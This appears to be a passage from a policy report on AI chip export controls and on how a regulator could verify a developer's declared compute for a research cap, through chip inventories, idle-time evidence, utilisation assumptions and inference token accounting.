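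Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, whose data centres the Bureau had approved in advance. Approval was either universal or national. Universal status was for companies based in the US or an allied country, and covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. National status covered one company in one country, with a ceiling that rose over time.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents |
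|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National allowance, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National allowance with government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

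The "country cap" covered only chips outside approved data centres, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. Several approved companies could operate in one country, and five with national status could together have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by 2027, about 32 times the basic national allowance.

### A company placing chips abroad

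The rule set no fixed ceiling for companies with universal status, but it limited where they could place their chips. They could place at most 25 percent of their chips, measured by TPP, outside the US and the allied countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A US company also had to keep at least half its compute in the US.

Suppose the invented developer is American, has universal status and owns its whole fleet of one million H100-equivalents. It wants to build data centres in Norway, which is on the allied list, and in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India and Brazil, which are not.

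| Location | Original plan | Plan that meets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 450,000 | 540,000 |
| Norway | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| UAE | 120,000 | 70,000 |
| India | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Brazil | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **1,000,000** |

The original plan exceeds every limit. It puts 55 percent of the fleet outside the US, 30 percent outside the US and allied countries, and more than 7 percent in each of the UAE, India and Brazil. Reducing each of those three to 70,000 lowers their combined share to 21 percent, and the developer can keep the other 90,000 in the US. To use the full 25 percent, it would need to build in a fourth non-allied country.

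It could also raise the limits by buying more chips for use at home. With a fleet of 1.43 million chips, it could place 100,000 in the UAE. Older chips would count if they met the rule's definition of advanced.

The ratios counted chips by ownership. If the developer owned only 400,000 of the chips it used and rented the rest, its limit in the UAE would fall to 28,000, but the rented chips would count toward their owners' limits. Counting by ownership suits a rule about where chips are, but a research budget has to count them by use.

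### Security conditions and reports

Approved data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The physical requirements included windowless server areas and either guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

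The rule also protected the weights of the most advanced models. Data centres had to store them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the data centre had to restrict that interface to narrow, reviewed functions.

Twice a year, each company with universal or national status had to report the number and type of its chips at each facility, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. It also had to account for chips it had lost, sold or moved. Companies with national status had to list their customers and explain how they could show that chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby secure servers. All approved companies had to keep records for five years and let the Bureau inspect them.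 A company that broke the conditions could lose its status worldwide.

### Why the Bureau limited chips

The Bureau wanted to keep the most advanced AI models, and the chips that could train them, away from China and other adversaries. It pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without such controls. Since training a leading model requires a large cluster, the Bureau reasoned that it could restrict large purchases without restricting most trade. It aimed to keep the ceilings for national status about 12 months behind the cluster size the most advanced models would need.

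Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, adds a commercial reason for limiting where data centres are built. Companies tend to choose places with cheap power and government incentives, but these places may not share US priorities or be easy to shield from Chinese influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the rule as a diplomatic tool too, since the US could offer chips for political and technological concessions.

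The allowance gave a country more computing power than its stated purpose suggests. At 40 percent utilisation, 49,900 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the rule's threshold for controlling model weights, in about two months. The allowance would therefore have kept a country behind the leading developers only if their training runs grew well beyond that threshold, as the Bureau expected.

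The fixed allowance would also have shrunk relative to the leading fleets as they grew. If a fleet 20 times the size of the allowance grew by 180 percent a year, the rate in the AI Futures Project's model, it would be about 157 times the size of the allowance after two years. The ceilings for national status rose 2.7-fold during 2026, about as fast as this fleet, but only by about another fifth in 2027.

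### Objections from industry and allies

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) calls the limits poorly calibrated and says the Bureau ignored market data and industry expertise. The association represents companies that stood to lose sales, but its objection that the national quota took no account of what chips were for also matters for a research budget. The quota counted a hospital's server the same as one that trained AI models. The exemption for small orders would have helped the hospital, but not a large company that used thousands of chips for ordinary business.

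Allied governments objected too. In January 2025 the European Commission said it was concerned that the rule restricted some EU members and not others. A company in Poland faced limits that a company in Germany didn't, although both operate in the EU's single market. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argues that the rule was very unlikely to work and might achieve the opposite of what the US intended. For example, countries short of American chips could have bought Chinese ones instead. The number they could buy would have depended on Chinese production, so the allowances might have had a different effect in 2025 than in 2027.

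### Dropped before it took effect

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the department also issued guidance on chips used to train AI models, on preventing the diversion of American chips, and on the use of advanced Chinese chips.

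No country ever had to stay within its allowance, so the rule's history can't show whether allowances would have slowed foreign AI development, increased smuggling or helped Chinese chip makers. The Bureau set up a public dashboard showing how much of its allowance each country had used, but last updated it on January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide licensing system, which the Bureau of Industry and Security then stopped enforcing. Quartz (2026) describes questions about whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia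 to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. In May 2026 the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older requirement still applied.

### Deals and promotion instead of quotas

The Trump administration turned from rationing chips to promoting exports. In July 2025, the White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* called for a national effort to spread American AI abroad. The programme that followed in October selects and promotes packages of American AI technology for other countries (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*).

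The administration negotiated large chip sales separately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Measured by TPP, that is about 133,000 H100-equivalents per company, more than two and a half times the basic allowance the old rule gave a whole country. The department made the sales conditional on security and reporting requirements.

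Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes making outside oversight a regular part of such arrangements, with stricter oversight where the risk is higher. The firm helped design a compliance system for G42 and acknowledges its interest in the matter. The paper leaves open who should accredit the overseers and how to control their conflicts of interest. A regulator would have to answer the same questions about auditors of a research budget.

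The US now considers licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for US buyers, testing by a third party in the US, and checks on customers and remote access.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad instead of importing chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, in force since November 19, as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around chip controls.

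Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. An operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the chips between linked data centres that share work. The rule also covers chips that a data centre first used for other customers and later switched to Chinese ones. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions.

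The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. The Bureau kept a provision from the earlier rule that subjects chip makers abroad to US controls worldwide if they use certain American technology.

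The remote-access rule comes closer to capping research compute than the country allowances did, because it depends on who uses the chips after they are installed. But it doesn't limit how much of the chips' computing power goes to research. A data centre below the threshold could rent chips to a Chinese customer that uses all of them for AI research, and the rule would not be triggered.

The threshold also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. Suppose one Chinese company rents 750 H100s for two weeks and another rents 5,000 for two days. The first uses more chip-hours, 252,000 against 240,000, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP. A regulator that wanted to limit the amount of research would need to count hours as well as chips.

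### What a research budget could reuse

The Diffusion Rule barred approved companies from training a model above its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a country outside the US and allied list, and from renting chips to companies from those countries for such training. But it explicitly allowed inference and didn't restrict smaller experiments. The 70,000 H100-equivalents that the invented developer could place in the UAE would supply 23.5 million chip-hours if they ran nonstop for two weeks. The developer could have used all of those chip-hours for research agents and small experiments.

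Even the basic national allowance would have supplied 16.8 million chip-hours every two weeks, as much as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave the hypothetical developer for capabilities research. A country could therefore have stayed within its allowance and still done as much research as a leading American company under a strict cap.

Counting parent companies and subsidiaries together, as the Diffusion Rule did, would stop a developer from escaping a US research cap by moving its research to a foreign subsidiary. A regulator could also publish a schedule of ceilings, as the rule did, and use it to tighten the cap over several years, so that companies would know the limits before they ordered chips.

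The twice-yearly reports on each facility's chips could help establish the total compute a developer has to account for, but not how the developer used it. Under the Diffusion Rule, American companies' compliance with the 50 percent limit was checked only on the two reporting dates each year. Two checks a year may be enough to track where chips are, since moving tens of thousands of them abroad and back takes time and leaves shipping records. But a developer can switch chips from serving customers to research within an hour, so enforcing a research cap requires continuous job logs.

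The penalties could also carry over. The Diffusion Rule let the Bureau withdraw a company's approved status and refuse it further chips. Losing access to chips would deter a developer that needs to keep adding them much more than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An American regulator would need new legal powers to block domestic purchases in this way, because export controls don't cover them.

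## Checking the declared total against the stock of chips

A developer can honestly describe every job it declares and still mislead a regulator by leaving out some of its chips. A verifier therefore needs an inventory of the developer's chips that records when each one arrived and left and how long it was in service. Unless stated otherwise, chip-hours in this section are the hours chips were available, whether or not the developer used them.

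The inventory also has to catch overstatement. When the cap is a share of total compute, a developer can raise its research allowance by listing chips it doesn't have. Under a 15 percent cap, listing 50,000 nonexistent H100-equivalents would add 16.8 million chip-hours a fortnight to the declared total and 2.5 million to the research allowance.

### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers can only roughly estimate a company's stock of chips without access to its records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the stocks of five developers at the end of 2025, with ranges that Epoch considers 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

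| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Range relative to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | −36% to +61% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | −10% to +14% |

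The OpenAI figure is based on the company's statement that its computing used about 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet has roughly the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. It also allows a 10 percent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads, in which case there would be fewer chips. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

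For Anthropic, the two kinds of evidence conflict. It reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other uses. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published chip counts for its main sites. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly different median of 635,000 for SpaceXAI.

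If outsiders could estimate the invented developer's fleet as precisely as they have estimated OpenAI's, they would put its fortnightly total somewhere between 241 million and 421 million chip-hours. They might notice if the developer left half its fleet out of its declaration, but they would not notice a missing tenth. The OpenAI estimates also came out more than eight months after the date they describe, and OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling every year. A regulator that checks declarations every fortnight therefore needs records from inside the industry.

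### The records and their errors

**Manufacturer shipments.** A chip maker usually has no reason to hide its sales, so its delivery records are a good place to start. For chips that a developer designs itself, the verifier can go to the supplier, such as Broadcom, which sells Google its TPUs.

But delivered chips may not be running yet. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a company that assembles servers. The chips then have to reach a data centre and be installed. Epoch assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, and estimates that only about 69 percent of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. If the same were true of a developer with one million H100-equivalents, a verifier relying on shipments alone would overstate its working fleet by about 310,000.

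Public sales figures also rarely identify the final buyer. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but Meta had said in January that it planned to buy 340,000 of one generation alone. Meta never confirmed whether it did. A verifier with access to Nvidia's order book could check how many Meta bought, at least through direct sales.

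**Purchase and lease contracts.** Contracts state who will receive chips and when, but deliveries can run late. Meta's contract with the cloud company CoreWeave averages about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the contract's average. Counting the whole contract would have added chips that Meta couldn't yet use.

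A serial-number registry tracks each chip from owner to owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that makers register every high-performance chip at manufacture, and that the registry record its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which would give companies a reason to record sales promptly.

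A new registry would start without the chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock in May at about 20 million H100-equivalents, twenty times the size of the invented developer's fleet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, argues that older chips would still matter as newer ones are added, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. For a known developer, inspectors could register the existing chips on their first visit.

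**Financial accounts.** Auditors already check what companies spend on equipment, but the published totals mix chips with buildings, and in Amazon's case with warehouses. The internal asset register is more useful because it lists individual purchases. It can still mislead, since a company may write a chip's value down to zero while the chip is still running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks because companies can forge documents, though it adds that forgery becomes harder when employees can safely report it.

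**Cloud invoices.** Cloud companies commonly bill by the chip-hour, so an itemised invoice comes close to the figure the verifier needs. A lump sum is much less informative, because the number of chips it implies depends on the price assumed. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. That would pay for about 860,000 H100-equivalents at $2 per H100-equivalent hour, a rate Epoch AI uses elsewhere, but about 380,000 at the roughly $4.50 implied by Google's deal with SpaceX. Customers also pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them, so an invoice can't show that a chip was idle.

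*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they had access to the sites, whereas chips that securely report their own location need more development.

Inspectors could check a sample instead of counting every chip, but they would have to sample in both directions. If they pick entries from the developer's list and look for those chips, they can find listed chips that don't exist. To find chips missing from the list, they have to pick racks in the building and look up the serial numbers. If 1 percent of the racks were missing from the list, a random check of 300 racks would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. This works only if the inspectors can choose from every rack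 in the building, so they would also need to check the building's plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. These checks wouldn't find data centres that the developer never mentions.

### Calculating the total

With dated records, the verifier can calculate the total for a 336-hour reporting period:

**chip-hours available = (chips at the start × 336) + (chips delivered × hours left) − (chips retired × hours left)**

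"Hours left" means the hours from a chip's delivery or retirement to the end of the period. Subtracting the time chips spent in storage, in repair or waiting for installation gives the chip-hours in service.

Suppose the hypothetical developer starts the fortnight with 985,000 H100-equivalents. At the end of day 7 it receives 16,000 GB200s, which count as 40,000 H100-equivalents, and retires 10,000 H100s. Half of the new chips go into use three days later, and the rest are still not in use when the fortnight ends. Over the fortnight, an average of 20,000 H100-equivalents are in repair and 10,000 are in storage as spares.

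| Step | H100-equivalents | Hours | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet at the start | 985,000 | 336 | 331.0 |
| Delivery | 40,000 | 168 | +6.7 |
| Retirement | 10,000 | 168 | −1.7 |
| **Available** | | | **336.0** |
| New chips, first half | 20,000 | 72 | −1.4 |
| New chips, second half | 20,000 | 168 | −3.4 |
| In repair | 20,000 | 336 | −6.7 |
| Spares | 10,000 | 336 | −3.4 |
| **In service** | | | **321.1** |

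The fleet averages one million H100-equivalents over the fortnight. A verifier who counted only on the last day would find 1,015,000 and overstate the total by 5 million chip-hours, while counting only on the first day would understate it by the same amount.

The dates matter as much as the number of chips. If the developer recorded the delivery a week late, the total would omit 6.7 million chip-hours. The verifier would catch this by checking the shipping company's delivery note, which the developer doesn't write. A false retirement would hide more compute over time, because the 10,000 H100s, if they kept running, would supply 3.4 million unrecorded chip-hours in every later fortnight. The verifier should keep retired chips in the inventory until a buyer or recycler confirms their serial numbers.

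### Matching owners, operators and renters

The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A third company may also sit between the owner and the user. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers.

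Baker and colleagues point out that declarations of ownership are less sensitive than declarations of use, since they contain no model weights or algorithms. A verifier could therefore compare them more freely.

The invented developer rents 250,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud provider. In this example, a finance company owns them, along with 10,000 spares, and leases all of them to the provider.

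| Company | Role | What it declares | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance company | Owner | Chips leased to the provider | 260,000 |
| Cloud provider | Operator | Chips rented to the developer | 250,000 |
| Cloud provider | Operator | Spares | 10,000 |
| Developer | Renter | Chips it had available | 230,000 |

Adding up all the declarations would give 750,000 chips, nearly three times the number that exist. If each company left the reporting to the others, the total would be zero. The verifier avoids both errors by taking the number of chips from the owner and using the other declarations to trace who controlled them.

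In this case the owner and the operator agree, but the developer declares 20,000 fewer chips than the provider says it supplied. Over a fortnight, the difference is 6.7 million chip-hours, or 2 percent of the developer's total. The provider may have rented those chips to someone else for part of the period, the two companies may have used different conversion ratios, or the developer may have left the chips out. If both declarations list serial numbers with start and end times, the verifier can find the chips in question and ask for evidence about only those.

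Start and end times matter most when a whole data centre changes hands. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If SpaceX recorded the handover to Anthropic two weeks before Anthropic did, about 94 million chip-hours would appear in neither company's declaration, and if SpaceX recorded it two weeks after Anthropic, they would appear in both.

Matching is harder when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on its partners' platforms and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to its models, and received only a fifth of the revenue. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding such chips could change its estimates of the two developers' fleets by about 10 to 25 percent. As with other rented chips, whoever decides what runs on them should declare their use. Otherwise, a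 developer could raise its research allowance by counting chips it doesn't control.

Two declarations are useful only if they come from companies with different interests. Google DeepMind gets its chips from its parent company, Google, so the verifier must examine how Google divides up all its chips. A cloud provider could also help a valued customer hide chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that failing to report one would be evidence of complicity.

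### Evidence for idle time

An inventory shows that a chip existed, but a developer can still hide research by claiming the chip was idle. The invented developer declares 23.5 million idle chip-hours. If it had used all of them for research, they would equal nearly half of the 50.4 million chip-hours that a 15 percent cap allows. The developer's job scheduler log can't show whether a chip was really idle, because a job that bypassed the scheduler would leave the same gap in the log as an idle chip. Each kind of idle time therefore needs evidence from another source, such as the following.

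| Reason given | Chip-hours (millions) | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet switched on | 4.8 | Installers' completion records, network connection dates |
| In repair | 6.7 | Repair records and manufacturer's returns, by serial number |
| Spares in storage | 3.4 | Seals, cameras, surprise counts |
| Switched on without a job | 8.6 | Network traffic, temperature readings, electricity meters |
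| **Total** | **23.5** | |

Chips that stay off for a long time are the easiest to check. An inspector can seal a storage room or disconnect a rack and return later to see whether anyone has touched it. MIRI's draft treaty would require continual verification that powered-off chips aren't operating.

Chips that are switched on but between jobs are harder to check, because the gaps may last only minutes and occur on thousands of machines. A chip that is waiting for data during a job counts as in use, even if it does little arithmetic, because the job still occupies it. Outside estimates don't help with this, since Epoch counts all the chips a developer has available but doesn't estimate how often they are idle.

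A regulator could count idle time as part of the unexplained remainder unless the developer provides evidence for it. If the invented developer had evidence for everything except the 8.6 million idle chip-hours between jobs, its remainder would be 2.6 percent of the total. It could reduce the remainder by scheduling its work on fewer racks and switching off the rest, which would also save electricity and leave the verifier with fewer chips to watch.

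## Checking whether declared work fills the chip-hours

Even if the inventory is complete and every declared job really ran, a developer can still have room for hidden research, because the jobs may have needed fewer chip-hours than it declared. Chip-hours here exclude idle time, which the verifier has already subtracted. Baker and colleagues trace the problem to utilisation, the fraction of its peak rate at which a chip runs. Utilisation can be less than 1 percent or about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, and no simple outside measurement shows which. If a job that took ten hours could have run twice as fast, the chip had five hours for other work.

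Spare capacity matters most in work that a cap doesn't cover, such as customer serving. A developer gains little by hiding an experiment inside a declared research job, since all of that job's hours count toward the cap anyway. Under a 20 percent cap, the invented developer declares 171.4 million chip-hours of customer serving every fortnight. If it could serve the same customers with 10 percent fewer, it could use the other 17.1 million for hidden research, equal to a quarter of its official allowance.

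Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to look for this spare capacity. The verifier can assume that declared jobs ran efficiently and count chip-hours; estimate how many operations the chips performed and compare that with the number declared; or match each job to its physical signature.

### Assuming that declared jobs ran efficiently

Here the verifier counts the chip-hours in use and calculates how many the declared work would have needed on well-run chips:

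**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)**

The verifier can count chip-hours with electricity meters on each server and cameras to deter tampering. It can calculate the declared operations from the model, data and code. It can get the peak rate from the chip's specifications or, if the chip's maker might be helping the developer, by taking a sample chip apart. The assumed utilisation is the hardest figure to get. Baker and colleagues would set it high so that a developer can't free up chip time for undeclared work by running its jobs more efficiently than the verifier expects.

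Suppose the developer declares a safety-research training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that occupied 25,000 H100s for the whole fortnight, or 8.4 million chip-hours.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained (millions) | Unexplained (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 2.8 |

If the developer's software achieves 40 percent, the declaration is honest, but a verifier that assumes 60 percent will wrongly suspect the developer of hiding 2.8 million chip-hours. If the software achieves 60 percent and the verifier assumes 40, the developer can hide 2.8 million chip-hours of research and the figures will still add up.

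Training runs commonly reach about 50 percent utilisation, according to Baker and colleagues, so the range of plausible assumptions is fairly narrow for large runs. It is wider for small experiments and inference. To protect honest developers, the verifier could assume the best utilisation that others have achieved on similar jobs instead of a theoretical maximum. It could also help less efficient developers improve their software, and perhaps pay them for the trouble. Between rival states, such help would be technology transfer. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem, so a regulator can't yet look up the figure in a standard table.

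### Counting operations, and the problem of recomputation

A verifier could estimate how many operations the chips performed instead of guessing how efficiently they ran. A chip that spends most of an hour waiting for data performs few operations, so an honest developer whose chips run inefficiently has few operations to account for. The usual proposal is to estimate operations from electricity use, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the number formats and clock speeds that determine how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy.

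Even a perfect count might not match an honest declaration, because training software often calculates some results twice. The model processes the data in a forward pass, and a backward pass then works out how to adjust each weight. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software discards some and calculates them again later.

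Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts each operation the job needs once, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the run took 7 million H100-hours, its model FLOP utilisation was about 40 percent and its hardware FLOP utilisation about 60 percent. A verifier that compared the two totals would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, half the declared amount, even though the operator had hidden nothing.

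The verifier can allow for recomputation by multiplying the declared operations by an agreed ratio of hardware to model FLOP. But a generous ratio lets the developer hide work. If the verifier accepts a ratio of 1.5 and the developer recomputes nothing, the developer can perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret research for every 10²⁵ FLOP it declares.

The structure of training suggests that the limit could be lower. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass once brings the total to eight, a ratio of 1.33. A developer that claims 1.5 is repeating more than one full forward pass, and the verifier could ask why. Baker and colleagues also consider a ratio of 1, which would leave no room for undeclared work but would effectively ban recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. In inference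 the ratio is normally 1 already, so counting operations is simpler.

Counting operations has the same weakness as a budget in FLOP, because agents writing text add far less to the count than training does. Hidden agents could therefore fit within an error margin that seems acceptable for large training runs.

### Matching physical signatures

The third method treats a chip-hour as explained if its physical trace, such as the pattern of power draw or of data moving in and out of the server, looks like that of a declared job. The verifier needs sensors on each server, or even each chip, and a reference trace for each kind of job, which it can record by running the job on similar hardware that it controls. In an experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a detector developed using only idle and inference traces flagged at least 99.9 percent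 of the time windows containing prohibited training.

Baker and colleagues worry that a developer could run a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. A more basic problem for a research budget is that even a signature that reliably separates training from inference won't distinguish a customer's inference requests from a research agent's.

This method disadvantages slow developers less than assuming a utilisation does, because a slow job still has a recognisable trace. It works less well for developers that change their software often. An improvement to the serving code can alter the trace, and the verifier would see an unknown pattern until someone recorded a new reference. But a changed trace may also reveal that a developer has found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation, so Baker and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

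### From tokens to chip-hours

Customer serving needs its own calculation, because a chip reads prompts much faster than it writes answers:

**chip-hours needed = (prompt tokens ÷ tokens a chip reads per hour) + (output tokens ÷ tokens a chip writes per hour)**

Suppose the invented developer claims 63.8 million chip-hours of customer serving and declares 100 billion requests. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in which the average request has about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 output tokens. At those lengths, the developer's requests would total 540 trillion prompt tokens and 60 trillion output tokens.

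The model in this example has 70 billion one-byte weights and runs on servers with eight H100s. Reading a token takes 140 billion FLOP. At half the peak 8-bit rate, each chip reads about 7,100 tokens a second, so the prompts take 21.0 million chip-hours.

The speed at which the server reads memory limits how fast it can generate tokens. To add one token to every request in a batch, it reads 70 gigabytes of weights, plus an assumed one gigabyte of cache per request. Its eight chips together read 26.8 terabytes a second. The table gives the highest generation speeds that this rate allows, ignoring delays while the chips exchange results.

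| Requests at once per server | Tokens a second for each customer | Tokens written a second per chip | Chip-hours for writing (millions) | Chip-hours with prompts (millions) | Unexplained out of 63.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 335 | 419 | 39.8 | 60.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 158 | 1,971 | 8.5 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| 500 | 47 | 2,939 | 5.7 | 26.7 | 37.1 |

The same declared tokens can account for nearly all of the claimed chip-hours or less than half of them, depending on how many requests the server processes at once. With 500 requests at once, 37.1 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is about three quarters of what a 15 percent cap would allow for capabilities research. Most of the difference comes from going from ten requests to a hundred. Beyond that, the server spends most of its time reading caches, so larger batches reduce the chip-hours needed by much less.

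Assuming 50 percent utilisation for all the work would have misled the verifier here. The 600 trillion tokens take 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 23.3 million chip-hours at that rate. A developer that honestly served ten requests at a time would appear to have 40.5 million unexplained chip-hours, because its chips would run at only about 3 percent of their peak arithmetic rate while generating tokens.

### Response times as an honest reason and an excuse

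A developer may have a good reason to use small batches, such as serving customers faster. If it promises customers 150 tokens a second, each server in this example can handle 108 requests at once, and the developer needs about 29 million chip-hours. At 300 tokens a second, each server can handle only 19 requests at once, and the total rises to about 44 million. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could help verify such a promise by measuring how fast responses arrive. An auditor could also buy access like any other customer and time the responses. The verifier could then allow more chip-hours for traffic that customers demonstrably received quickly, and assume large batches for work that can wait overnight.

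Response times can fail to reveal undeclared research. Suppose the developer serves ten customers at once and secretly adds ten research requests to each batch. The server produces about 1.8 times as much text, but each customer's speed falls by only 11 percent, from 335 to 298 tokens a second. A customer might attribute that to heavy demand. The developer needs no extra chips for this, and its log of customer tokens remains accurate.

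Token counts also need some detail before a verifier can convert them:

- **Repeated prompts.** A server can reuse stored results for text it has already read. If 60 percent of the prompt tokens in the example were repeats, reading the rest would take 8.4 million chip-hours instead of 21.0 million. The developer should therefore declare stored and newly processed tokens separately.
- **Active weights.** Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion but uses about 17 billion at a time, so basing the arithmetic on the full model would overstate it more than twentyfold.
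- **Long texts.** The rule of two FLOP per weight per token omits some of the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Cankaya estimates that this work can equal the arithmetic in much of the rest of the model once the text is about three times as long as the model's internal width. For a width of 8,192, that is about 25,000 tokens, a length that agents can easily reach.

The verifier would do better to measure throughput on a test server, with the developer's own software and a realistic mix of requests, than to rely on formulas. It would have to repeat the test when the software changed, or the developer could keep claiming the old, slower speed.

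### Re-running a sample of the declared work

All these calculations give a developer credit for the work it declares, so the verifier also needs evidence that the work happened. It can choose some jobs at random after they finish, rerun parts of them, and compare the results with the developer's records. The developer has to commit to its records beforehand, for example by handing over digital fingerprints of them, so that it can't change them once it knows which jobs the verifier chose.

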